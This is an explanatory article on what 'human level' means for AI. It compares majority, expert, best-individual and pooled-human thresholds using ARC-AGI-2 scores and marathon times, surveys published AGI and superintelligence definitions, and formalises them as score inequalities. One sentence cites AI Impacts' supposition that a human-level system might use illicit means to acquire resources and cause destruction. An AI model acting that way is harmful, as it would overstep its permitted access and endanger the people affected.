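# When AI matches most people and when it matches every person: defining and measuring the thresholds

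## What "human level" can mean

In ordinary usage, an AI system is at "human level" when it does a task or range of tasks about as well as people do. The phrase does not specify which people. It may refer to a typical adult, a trained specialist, the best individual alive, or an imaginary person with everyone's combined abilities. A system can meet one of these standards and miss another on the same test.

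That has happened on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmark, listed two human results at launch. The average tester scored 60%, and the testers as a panel scored 100%, with credit for each task that at least two people solved. By November 2026 the best AI score in ARC Prize's *Results* was 95.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-6.2, and the best models from Google and Anthropic were within two points of it.

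The best systems on this benchmark are far ahead of the average tester but still short of the testers taken together, so one can truthfully either claim or deny that AI has passed human level on it. Those two figures don't show whether the systems are ahead of the best single person. *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a forum post, says that its author knows of no one who has scored 100% on the tasks ARC Prize uses to rank AI systems, and doubts that anyone would, without ruling it out.

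### Baselines, populations and ceilings

The 60% is a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks that the AI system gets. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes 407 volunteers who worked on the puzzles in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Only about 70% of those who registered turned up. A claim such as "better than the average person" is about a much larger group, perhaps all adults, called the claim's reference population. How well a few hundred volunteers represent that population is a separate question from their performance on the tasks.

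A percentile is the share of a reference population that scores below a given result, so it depends on which population is chosen. Marathon running is a simple example because every runner covers the same distance and the only score is a time. *Pacing strategy patterns and performance outcomes in marathon running* covers 78,912 people who finished the Boston Marathon between 2015 and 2017. Their median time was 3:46:19, meaning that half of them were faster and half slower. Only 7.0% ran under three hours, so a runner who takes exactly three hours is faster than about 93% of finishers, which is the 93rd percentile. The same time is at the 88th percentile among the men, 12.1% of whom broke three hours, and at the 99th among the women.

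The mean Boston time was 3:52:53, more than six minutes slower than the median, because it is raised by a tail of slow finishers. The slowest took 8:23:27. Someone who finishes in 3:50 has therefore beaten the average but lost to more than half of the field. This matters for AI because the people who run benchmarks often publish only an average, and readers take "above the average human score" to mean "better than most people". On ARC-AGI-2 that reading is probably right. For most testers to have scored above 95.8% while the average stayed at 60%, the rest would have had to average under 25%. The reading could easily be wrong where a system leads the human average by only two or three points.

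The typical runner differs from race to race. The New York City Marathon recorded 830,255 finishes between 1999 and 2019, with a mean time of 4:22:21 for men and 4:49:04 for women, according to *The Influence of Environmental Conditions on Pacing in Age Group Marathoners*. Those means are about 39 and 45 minutes slower than Boston's, at least partly because Boston gives most of its places to runners who have met a qualifying time. Neither field resembles the adult population, because most adults have never run a marathon. The median adult therefore has no marathon time, and the claim that a machine "runs a marathon better than most people" is either trivially true or a claim about marathon runners only.

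A test's ceiling is the highest score it can give, and it cannot distinguish between test-takers who reach it. A stopwatch has no ceiling that matters in practice, but a pass mark does. If race organisers recorded only who finished within six hours, the winner and the median runner would have identical results. Any benchmark with a finite list of right-or-wrong tasks has a ceiling at 100%, and often a practical one slightly lower. On ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues observe that people at the upper end of the intelligence distribution could solve over 97% of the tasks without much effort, so the test could not measure how far such people differ from each other. It no longer separates the leading AI systems either. Ten entries in ARC Prize's table, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, share a score of exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, while their scores on the harder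 ARC-AGI-2 range from 89.2% to 95.8%. When a machine and a very able person both reach the ceiling, the test cannot show which of them is better at the underlying skill.

### Four thresholds

The London Marathon of 26 April 2026 had nearly the whole range of human performance on one course. World Athletics' *Sawe breaks two-hour barrier with 1:59:30 world record at London Marathon* (2026) reports that Sabastian Sawe of Kenya won in 1:59:30, a world record subject to ratification. Around 60% of participants uploaded their runs to the app Strava, and runABC's *TCS London Marathon reflections for 2026* gives median times among them of 3:59:06 for men and 4:39:28 for women. The median man therefore took six seconds more than twice Sawe's time. The tenth man finished in 2:06:14, less than seven minutes behind Sawe but nearly two hours ahead of the median man.

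A system reaches the majority threshold when it does at least as well as more than half of the reference population. For a running machine measured against the men in the Strava data, that means a time just under four hours.

The expert threshold is the point at which a system matches an expert baseline, which is a human baseline taken from people trained in the field. It is the least precise of the four thresholds because there is no fixed amount of training that makes someone an expert. The Boston study puts everyone who finished in under three hours in its "high-performance" group, but the first ten men in London were all at least 53 minutes faster than that. A machine that ran a marathon in 2:30 would beat the Boston cutoff by 30 minutes and still be at least 23 minutes slower than any of those ten men. On some tests it is unclear who the experts are. Chollet and colleagues asked their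 testers about occupation, programming, mathematics and puzzle-solving, and found no clear relationship between any of these and performance on the ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

To reach the every-individual threshold, a system must do at least as well as the best member of the reference population. If that population is everyone, the marathon threshold is Sawe's 1:59:30. The threshold changes when someone sets a new record. The previous record was 65 seconds slower, so a machine that ran two hours flat in March 2026 would have beaten every official performance in history, but by May it would have been behind both Sawe and Yomif Kejelcha, who finished second to him in 1:59:41.

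The human pool is an imaginary test-taker who gets credit for every task that at least one tested person solved, or that a stated minimum number solved (two, in the case of ARC-AGI-2). In a single race the pool is only as fast as the winner, but across several events it does better overall than any real person. For example, Usain Bolt ran 100 metres in 9.58 seconds in 2009. A pool of just Bolt and Sawe would have both that sprint time and Sawe's marathon time, and no one has come close to matching both.

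For the same people on the same tasks, these standards can be partly ranked. A system that matches a pool in which at least one person solves each task must also match the best individual, and a system that matches the best individual must also match the majority. The expert threshold can fall anywhere in that range, depending on how much training helps the experts.

### Which people, which tasks, and how to combine the scores

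Calling a system "human-level" involves three choices, which usually go unstated. One is the choice of people, which includes both the reference population and the place within it that the system has to reach. Readers do not agree on a default. One commenter on *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a forum post that urges people to drop the phrase, had always taken it to mean the median person, or perhaps the mean. Another took it to cover anything from the 10th to the 100th percentile, and so counted programs that play the negotiation game Diplomacy as "definitely human-level", since they beat many players and lose to the best. The post uses the same programs to show how critics dismiss an achievement because the machine does not beat the best players. It objects that if human level meant being the best at everything, no human would reach it. The objection is sound against anyone who expects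 one system to match the best people in every field and calls that ordinary human ability. It has less force in a single field, where there is a best player and comparing the system with that player is meaningful.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, whereas the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) could attempt almost anything but did most of it badly. Musser uses this contrast in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* to argue that the level of an ability and its generality are independent dimensions. Calling a system "human level" combines the two in a single rating. A system that does well where people do badly, and the reverse, will therefore score above or below them depending on which tasks the test-maker chose.

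Test-makers also choose which tasks to exclude. ARC Prize dropped every candidate task that fewer than two people had solved, so the human pool's 100% on ARC-AGI-2 was certain before any AI system was tested. With those tasks included, the pool would have scored less than 100%, and the gap between it and the AI systems might have been smaller or larger. Choosing tasks also involves setting the conditions of the test. Eliud Kipchoge ran the marathon distance in 1:59:41 in 2019, but in an exhibition, and World Athletics counts Sawe as the first man to run a legal marathon in under two hours. A comparison between people and machines needs similar rules about time, tools and the number of tries. ARC-AGI-2 gives both people and AI systems two attempts at each task, but that rule doesn't settle how much time or which tools they should have.

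The way scores are combined is the least visible of the three choices, but a small example shows its effect. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people attempted the original 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. One scored 97% and the other 98%, and between them they solved every task, so they never missed the same one. Their results can be reported as an average of 97.5%, a best individual score of 98% or a pooled score of 100%. A machine that scored 99% would therefore exceed each person's score but not their pooled score.

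The last two figures differ in the order of the steps. For the best individual, one adds up each person's results and then picks the highest total. For the pool, one picks the best result on each task and then adds those up. An extra tester can raise the pool's score but can never lower it, so a pool of four hundred people is a harder standard to meet than a pool of two, even if the extra people are no more able than the first pair. Pooling can raise the score a lot without any participant becoming more able. In a 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1 for computer programs, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one entry.

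Whether a pool's performance should be called "human" is debatable. It does show that at least one person can do a task, which a test-maker needs to know before treating a machine's failure as a shortcoming. A pool is an odder thing to compare a machine with, though. The *Taboo* post says that a comparison with the best people in every discipline at once would be relevant only if humanity coordinated perfectly, and the testers in San Diego worked alone at their computers, without coordinating at all.

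These ambiguities affect two terms used in public debate, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the first in 1997. According to Musser's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* in Scientific American, it caught on as a name for systems with a human mind's flexibility across many domains, which tied it to the abilities of a typical or a skilled person. Its early advocates expected such systems to go on to surpass people and become "superintelligence", a word that points to the every-individual threshold or beyond. One of those advocates, Ben Goertzel, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Musser finds that many people now say AGI when they mean the higher standard.

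## Where published definitions set the bar

### DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind has tried to deal with these competing meanings by dividing AGI into levels. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions. One describes AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, but they point out that it doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Their own scheme rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well.

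The performance scale has five levels for AI systems. A Competent system (level 2) performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults. An Expert system (level 3) must reach at least the 90th percentile, and a Virtuoso system (level 4) at least the 99th. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, calls level 4 "Exceptional" instead. A Superhuman system (level 5) outperforms all humans, and Morris and colleagues call one that does so across a wide range of tasks artificial superintelligence (ASI).

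Morris and colleagues use the word "skilled" to limit the comparison to adults who have the relevant skill, so they would measure a system's English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. Competent AGI is therefore a majority threshold whose reference population changes from task to task. The population is nearly everyone for everyday conversation but a much smaller group for programming, which makes the programming bar higher than it sounds. If one adult in ten could program, the median programmer would be better at it than 95% of all adults.

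Level 1, Emerging, requires a system to be "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human" and sets no percentile. Because the comparison is with unskilled people, the step up to level 2 can be very large. In the programming example, a system could outperform nine in ten adults and still be at level 1. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 at level 1 in September 2023. They judged that such models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but fell short of it on most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

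It is easy to confuse people in general with people who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But under their own table, an Expert system must match the 90th percentile of adults who can draw, which is a much higher bar.

Morris and colleagues require a general system to handle "most cognitive tasks", including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical work. They decline to put a number on "most". They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are uneven too. Yet they also say that a system passing the majority of a future AGI benchmark would be general enough "for practical purposes". A system that managed 60% of the tasks would meet the majority standard but fall short of a very high share. They class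 systems only as narrow or general, and *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead. A system's level doesn't depend on its cost, speed or deployment, so a system that could do a job counts even if the law keeps it from doing so.

Morris and colleagues also place other people's definitions of AGI on their scale. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues match this definition to Virtuoso AGI, which is near the 99th percentile of skilled adults. They consider most older definitions a better fit for Competent AGI, which is near the 50th percentile.

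Definitions from the same laboratory can use different populations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind report, uses AGI for a system at "median human-level" on most cognitive tasks and equates this with Competent AGI. The two bars are about the same for tasks that nearly every adult can do. But the median human can do very little programming or organic chemistry, so in those fields a system could match the median human and still be far below Competent.

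### What people typically do and what the best people do

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote both papers, distinguishes two bars in his own statements. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described AGI as a machine that can handle the cognitive tasks "people can typically do, possibly more". He now sometimes calls this "minimal AGI". StationLM's summary of a December 2025 episode of *Google DeepMind: The Podcast* quotes him as saying an artificial agent must "at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do".

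Legg's higher bar, "full AGI", covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. People who develop new physics don't usually compose great symphonies, so a system that matched the best physicist alive in everything that physicist can do would still not be a full AGI. Legg's standard is closer to the combined abilities of all people. He puts the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expects full AGI three to six years after it.

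Legg also proposes a test for minimal AGI, in which the system must first pass a suite covering all typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people then spend months looking for weak points, with full access to every detail of the system, and it qualifies if they find none. Morris and colleagues would let a Competent AGI fail some tasks, but a system fails Legg's test if the teams find one ordinary task it can't do. His bar is lower in that a minimal AGI wouldn't have to write software or read an X-ray, since people typically can't.

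### Scoring one ability at a time

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), a DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, replaces the open-ended list of tasks with ten cognitive faculties. These are broad mental abilities that testers score separately. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

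The procedure has three stages. Testers first give the system a range of private tasks that test each faculty, and an independent body audits the tasks and the results. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

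Burnell and colleagues use adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma, as the reference population, and say the sample should be demographically representative of them. They want to capture the full range of human ability, but also to predict how systems will do in real situations, which often call for knowledge people get from school. Unlike Morris and colleagues, they don't require each person to already have the skill a task needs.

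Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile but don't call any of them AGI. A system below the median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real-world settings. A system above the median on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many settings. This is already a demanding profile, since at least half of all people fall below the median on something. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although they would want further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from that. They measure speed separately because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking, but they consider it important, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

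*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if it at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Its ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by analysing which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Speed is one of the domains and counts towards the score. Three others cover memory: working memory, the storage of long-term memories and their retrieval. The remaining six are mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, reading and writing, auditory processing and visual processing.

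Each domain contributes up to 10% to the total, and AGI is a score of 100%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, though newer models have since replaced both. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 9 of the 10 points for general knowledge. It got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what it learns. Even with full marks in the other nine domains, it would have scored 90%, below the threshold for AGI.

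Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on abilities that well-educated people frequently have, without setting a percentile. They expressly exclude a "superhuman aggregate" of everything such people collectively know. The bar is probably still above a typical well-educated adult. Their sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto (a way of posing a standing figure) in ancient sculpture. Many educated people could answer one of these, but far fewer could answer all three.

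### When cost, time and learning count

Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". The research project AI Impacts uses an economic definition. In its 2016 and 2022 surveys, it asked AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone adopts them.

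This bar is higher than Competent AGI in almost every way. It covers every task, including physical ones, compares the machine with people who do the work for a living, and limits what the machine can cost. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) asks whether a system that reproduced human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level. The answer depends on why one is asking. Such a system might still use illicit means to acquire resources and cause destruction, so its cost doesn't matter when assessing that risk, but it would be too expensive to replace anyone in an ordinary job.

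*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets a much lower bar for the same term, high-level machine intelligence. Its definition, taken from Müller and Bostrom, covers systems that match or beat "a typical human" in most professions. It doesn't require systems to handle every task, match workers in the field, or meet a cost limit.

Small changes in wording seem to affect forecasts a lot. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites surveys in which the median expert forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. It's hard to see which jobs would remain for another 69 years after machines reached that level, so much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were asked.

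The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey requires AGI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Covering every occupation makes this standard much harder to meet than Expert AGI, which uses the same percentile but covers only most tasks. A system better than 99% of lawyers and accountants would fail if it were only at the 80th percentile among translators.

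In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo added a time limit for the human experts to the definition. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-minute AGI has to beat what experts can do in a minute, and a one-month AGI has to beat what they can do in a month. Whether a system counts as AGI therefore depends on how long the experts get. Like *Levels of AGI*, Ngo's definition gives no number for either use of "most", but it does specify how much time the experts spend on each task.

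ARC Prize wants AGI to be able to acquire any skill a human can, and to do so efficiently. This follows François Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills on tasks it was not prepared for. If one program needs ten million practice games to reach a given strength at chess and another needs a thousand, the second is more intelligent by this definition, even though they play equally well. Aguilera Briones takes the reference population to be ordinary people faced with a new puzzle. But the definition covers a much wider range of skills than any ordinary person has, because "any skill a human can" acquire includes skills that only a few people ever master.

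### Bars at the top of the human range and beyond

Some definitions refer directly to the best people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists "top human-expert dominating AI" as one of several concepts related to AGI, meaning a system that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a system that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, says that AGI is often seen as the point where an AI can match human performance at all tasks, but he does not specify which human's performance he means. He says that superintelligence goes far beyond AGI.

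The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in his 2014 book of that name as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His 1998 definition was clearer about which humans it meant. It required an intellect much smarter than "the best human brains in practically every field", which is well above the every-individual threshold.

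The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The letter defines the term only in an introductory paragraph, which describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together. Those are very different bars for a task like designing an airliner, which no individual can do alone.

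Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Their example is tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and they expect an ASI to do the same work at least ten times faster. This is a higher bar than level 5 of Morris and colleagues, which requires a system to outperform each person individually. Genewein and colleagues also note that a system at expert level in every area, but no higher, would arguably be a form of superintelligence. They would place it between their AGI and their ASI.

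Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, has a ladder that does without percentiles altogether. It compares an AI with its own operators or opponents in one field at a time, mostly with chess as the example:

- A *strictly infrahuman* AI can do nothing that its operators can't, like a chess program of 1966 against a master.
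- An *infrahuman* AI is weaker than they are but sometimes finds a surprising move, as programs did by 1986.
- A *par-human* AI wins some games and loses others, like a home computer of 1991 against a strong amateur.
- A *high-human* AI plays as well as exceptionally competent people, as programs did just before 1996.
- A *superhuman* AI always wins, as programs did by 2006.
- An *efficient* AI gains nothing from human advice. Arbital puts chess at about this point in 2016, when teams of a person and a program were starting to lose to programs alone, but asks for a better source.
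- A *strongly superhuman* AI is far above people in a field with room for it, or wins in ways that they don't understand.
- An *optimal* AI plays perfectly, as computers have in checkers since 2007.

The levels don't always come in this order. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so optimal play in that game is not superhuman. An AI can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient, if it usually beats human masters easily but occasionally makes a move they can see is wrong. A percentile would not show that weakness, because the AI still finishes ahead of everyone. Genewein and colleagues considered defining ASI as a system whose performance would be virtually unchanged by adding a large group of people to it, which resembles efficiency in every field. They rejected this definition, partly because it could set the bar much higher if people can greatly extend their own abilities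 with AI.

The table sets out the main definitions.

| Definition | Compared with | Level required | Breadth | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | People without the skill | Equal or somewhat better | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Neither |
| Competent, Expert and Virtuoso AGI | Adults with the skill | 50th, 90th and 99th percentile | Most cognitive tasks | Neither |
| Level-5 ASI | All humans | Better than 100% | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Neither |
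| Ten-faculty profile | Adults with upper secondary education | No single bar; examples at the median and 99th percentile | Ten faculties | Speed measured separately |
| AGI score of 100% | Well-educated adults | All listed abilities; no percentile | Ten domains | Speed is a tenth of the score |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Human workers | Better; no percentile | Every task | Must be cheaper |
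| t-AGI | Experts in each task | Better than most | Most cognitive tasks | Experts have time t |
| Minimal AGI | People in general | What they can typically do | All typical cognitive tasks | Neither |
| Full AGI | The most accomplished people | Includes exceptional achievements | Entire range of human cognition | Neither |
| Superintelligence (2025 open letter) | All humans | Significantly better | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Neither |
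| ASI (*From AGI to ASI*) | Large groups of experts | Better | Virtually all tasks | Ten years' work, at least ten times faster |

### One system, several verdicts

Whether GPT-4 counts as AGI depends on the definition, even among people who largely agree about what it could do. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models, including GPT-4, were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt such a wide variety of things. Morris and colleagues placed the same generation of models at level 1 of 5 because they required reliable performance as well as breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 about a quarter of the marks they required for AGI.

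Aguilera Briones compared definitions more systematically. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim could hold under a definition that counts tasks won, if the chosen tasks were broad enough. Under DeepMind's levels, the systems rated as "Emerging". Under an economic definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence about the replacement of workers. It clearly failed under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which also uses the words "well-educated adult" but requires parity in every domain.

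He chose, scored and applied the definitions himself, and he acknowledges that others would have to repeat the exercise to validate it. Some of the evidence is also out of date. He answered no under Chollet's definition partly because the best entry in a 2025 contest solved only 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and leading systems have since scored far higher. His main point still holds, because higher scores don't help anyone choose between definitions.

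The definitions will also disagree about more capable systems. Suppose a system reaches the 60th percentile of skilled adults on 19 of every 20 cognitive tasks but costs three times as much as a worker. It would very likely be a Competent AGI. It would be too expensive to count as high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' sense, and it would fall short of the Forecasting Research Institute's 90th percentile. If the remaining tasks included something ordinary people do every day, Legg's searchers would also rule it out as a minimal AGI.

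### Whether "human" is a fixed comparator

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no definition based on human-level performance can work. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. There is no standard set of tasks for comparing them, no agreed way to combine their abilities into one score, and no standard for how much time or equipment they should get. "Human-level" therefore has no definite reference point, and Majumdar calls it a sociological comparison, not a definition.

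The objection is right about the bare phrase, but it has much less force against a definition that names its population and its tasks. Majumdar's own mathematics suggests why. He writes the claim that an agent *A* is an AGI as AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*), where *T* is a family of tasks, *μ* is how often each task comes up, *Π* is the way of scoring performance, and *B* is a budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. The claim has a definite meaning only when all four are specified. One can do the same for people by specifying who they are and giving them the same tasks, scoring and budget. Burnell and colleagues do much of this when they specify adults with a secondary education who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system. Their definition is unfinished because it leaves the scoring formula open.

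A related difficulty is that human ability changes as technology improves. In the extreme case, people could reach any level by building an ASI and having it do the task. Genewein and colleagues therefore fix the date of the comparison, measuring AGI against today's individuals and ASI against experts who have only the technology of 2010.

A fully specified claim holds only for the tasks it names. Majumdar proves that arbitrarily small changes to the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI. How worrying this is depends on what counts as a small change. If scores run from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can move the average by at most 0.01, so it can change the result only for a system within 0.01 of the bar. Slightly rewording every task could have a much larger effect.

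Majumdar's second objection, which a fixed baseline does not resolve, is that people are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense, because their abilities suit a narrow range of natural and cultural conditions. They fail at large-scale arithmetic, for example, which is trivial for a machine. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects Hendrycks and colleagues' definition for the same reason. If this is correct, a system could match the median adult, or the best one, on every task in a human test and still not be "general" in the sense that mathematicians would want, so matching people would not justify the "G" in AGI.

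## Turning "most people" and "every person" into formulas

Matching people can be defined exactly, even if people are not "general" in the mathematical sense. Aguilera Briones points out that definitions of AGI as beating people at "any" or "most" tasks don't specify the set of tasks, how to combine scores, or what counts as success. A table of scores, with an inequality that the scores must satisfy, specifies all three.

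The scores form a table with a row for each person and a column for each task. *S*(*h*,*t*) is the score of person *h* on task *t*, from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and *S*(AI,*t*) is the AI's score on the same task. The total *T*(*h*) is the average of person *h*'s row. Each cognitive faculty *f*, such as memory, is represented by a group of tasks, and *F*(*h*,*f*) is person *h*'s average score on that group. The thresholds are then conditions on the AI's scores.

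| What the AI must do | Condition |
|---|---|
| Match more than half of people on total score (majority threshold) | *T*(AI) ≥ *T*(*h*) for more than half of all *h* |
| Match the best total score (every-individual threshold) | *T*(AI) ≥ *T*(*h*) for every *h* |
| Match the best person on every task | *S*(AI,*t*) ≥ *S*(*h*,*t*) for every *h* and every *t* |
| Match the median on every faculty | *F*(AI,*f*) ≥ the median of *F*(*h*,*f*) over all *h*, for every *f* |

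For an expert threshold, one keeps the same inequalities and deletes the rows of people who lack the training.

### Five people and four tasks

Suppose that five people attempt four tasks, with these results:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
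| Human pool | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The mean total is 45% and the median is 50%. The best individual, D, scored 75%. The pool's score is 100%, because every task was solved by at least one person.

An AI that solves tasks 1, 2 and 3 also scores 75%. It ties with D and beats the other four people, so it reaches the every-individual threshold, which takes five comparisons, one total per person. Checking whether the AI matches everyone on every task takes 20 comparisons, one for each person on each task. It fails one of these because E can do task 4 and the AI can't.

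The total also doesn't show which task the AI failed. An AI that solved tasks 2, 3 and 4 would also tie with D, even though it failed the one task that four of the five people can do.

Without task 4, the AI, D and the pool would all score 100%, and the AI would meet every condition in the list. Aguilera Briones's main objection to such definitions is that whoever makes the claim chooses the tasks, and can add or drop some after seeing the results.

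Ties are common on a test this short, so the exact wording of a threshold matters. An AI that solved two tasks would do at least as well as four of the five people (A, B, C and E), which is enough for the majority threshold. But it would be at the 40th percentile, because only C and E score below it.

### Why the order of the words matters

Swapping "for every person" and "for every task" doesn't change the meaning when nothing else comes between them. In either order, the AI must pass all 20 comparisons.

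The order matters once one of the two phrases refers to "some" or "most" people. "For every task, some person solves it" is true of the five people above, which is why the pool scores 100%. "Some person solves every task" is false, since nobody scored more than 75%. The second statement implies the first, but not the other way round. "Humans can do all of these tasks" could mean either.

"Most" causes a similar problem. An AI that solves only task 1 does at least as well as most people on each task: all five people on task 1, three on task 2, three on task 3 and four on task 4. It can do everything that most of the group can do. But it matches only C on all four tasks, because each of the others can do something it can't, and its total score of 25% is half the median. An AI that can do whatever people typically can, which is roughly Shane Legg's bar for "minimal AGI", may therefore have a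 lower total score than the typical person, who can usually do a few things that most people can't.

As with the best individual and the pool, the order of adding and comparing matters. Adding the scores first lets the AI make up for its result on task 4 with its results on other tasks, which comparing task by task does not allow.

*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines superhuman AGI in this explicit form, with games instead of tasks. An AGI is superhuman if it outperforms a human player in at least one game, that player outperforms it in none, and experts never judge its strategy to be below average. The definition uses "some game" and "every game" but has only one human player, a "representative rational agent". If we apply it to the five-person example, treating tasks as games and leaving out the experts' judgment, the result depends on which person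 is the player. The AI that solves tasks 1, 2 and 3 is superhuman compared with C, because it outperforms C on two tasks and never loses to C. It is not superhuman compared with D, because they tie on every task, or with E, who outperforms it on task 4.

### Why the pool never scores below the best individual

Let *d* be the person with the best total and *m* the number of tasks. On each task the pool gets the highest score in the column, which can't be lower than *d*'s own score. Adding up the columns gives

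(1/*m*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> max<sub>*h*</sub> *S*(*h*,*t*) ≥ (1/*m*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *S*(*d*,*t*) = max<sub>*h*</sub> *T*(*h*).

The left-hand side is the pool's total and the right-hand side is the best individual's. They are equal only if nobody beats *d* on any task. In the example, E's success on task 4 accounts for the whole difference between D's 75% and the pool's 100%.

An AI can match the pool's total score without matching the best person on every task. Suppose we add a fifth task that none of the five people can solve, which lowers the pool's score to 80%. An AI that solves tasks 1, 2, 3 and 5 also scores 80%, but E still beats it on task 4. This can't happen when the pool scores 100%, because an AI then has to solve every task to match it.

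The inequality also depends on crediting the pool with a task if at least one person solves it. Suppose A had failed task 2 and only D had solved it. Under a rule that requires two solvers, as on ARC-AGI-2, the pool would get credit only for tasks 1 and 3 and would score 50%, below D's 75%. ARC-AGI-2 avoids this because ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people had solved.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence against a higher standard than the pool. Their human "collective" is the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or a group of the ideal size. If the group can be a single person, and a different one for each task, the collective never scores below the pool, and it scores higher whenever people can solve something together that none of them could alone. A real committee could score below the pool.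 If the five people worked on task 4 together, E would have the answer but would still have to convince the other four.

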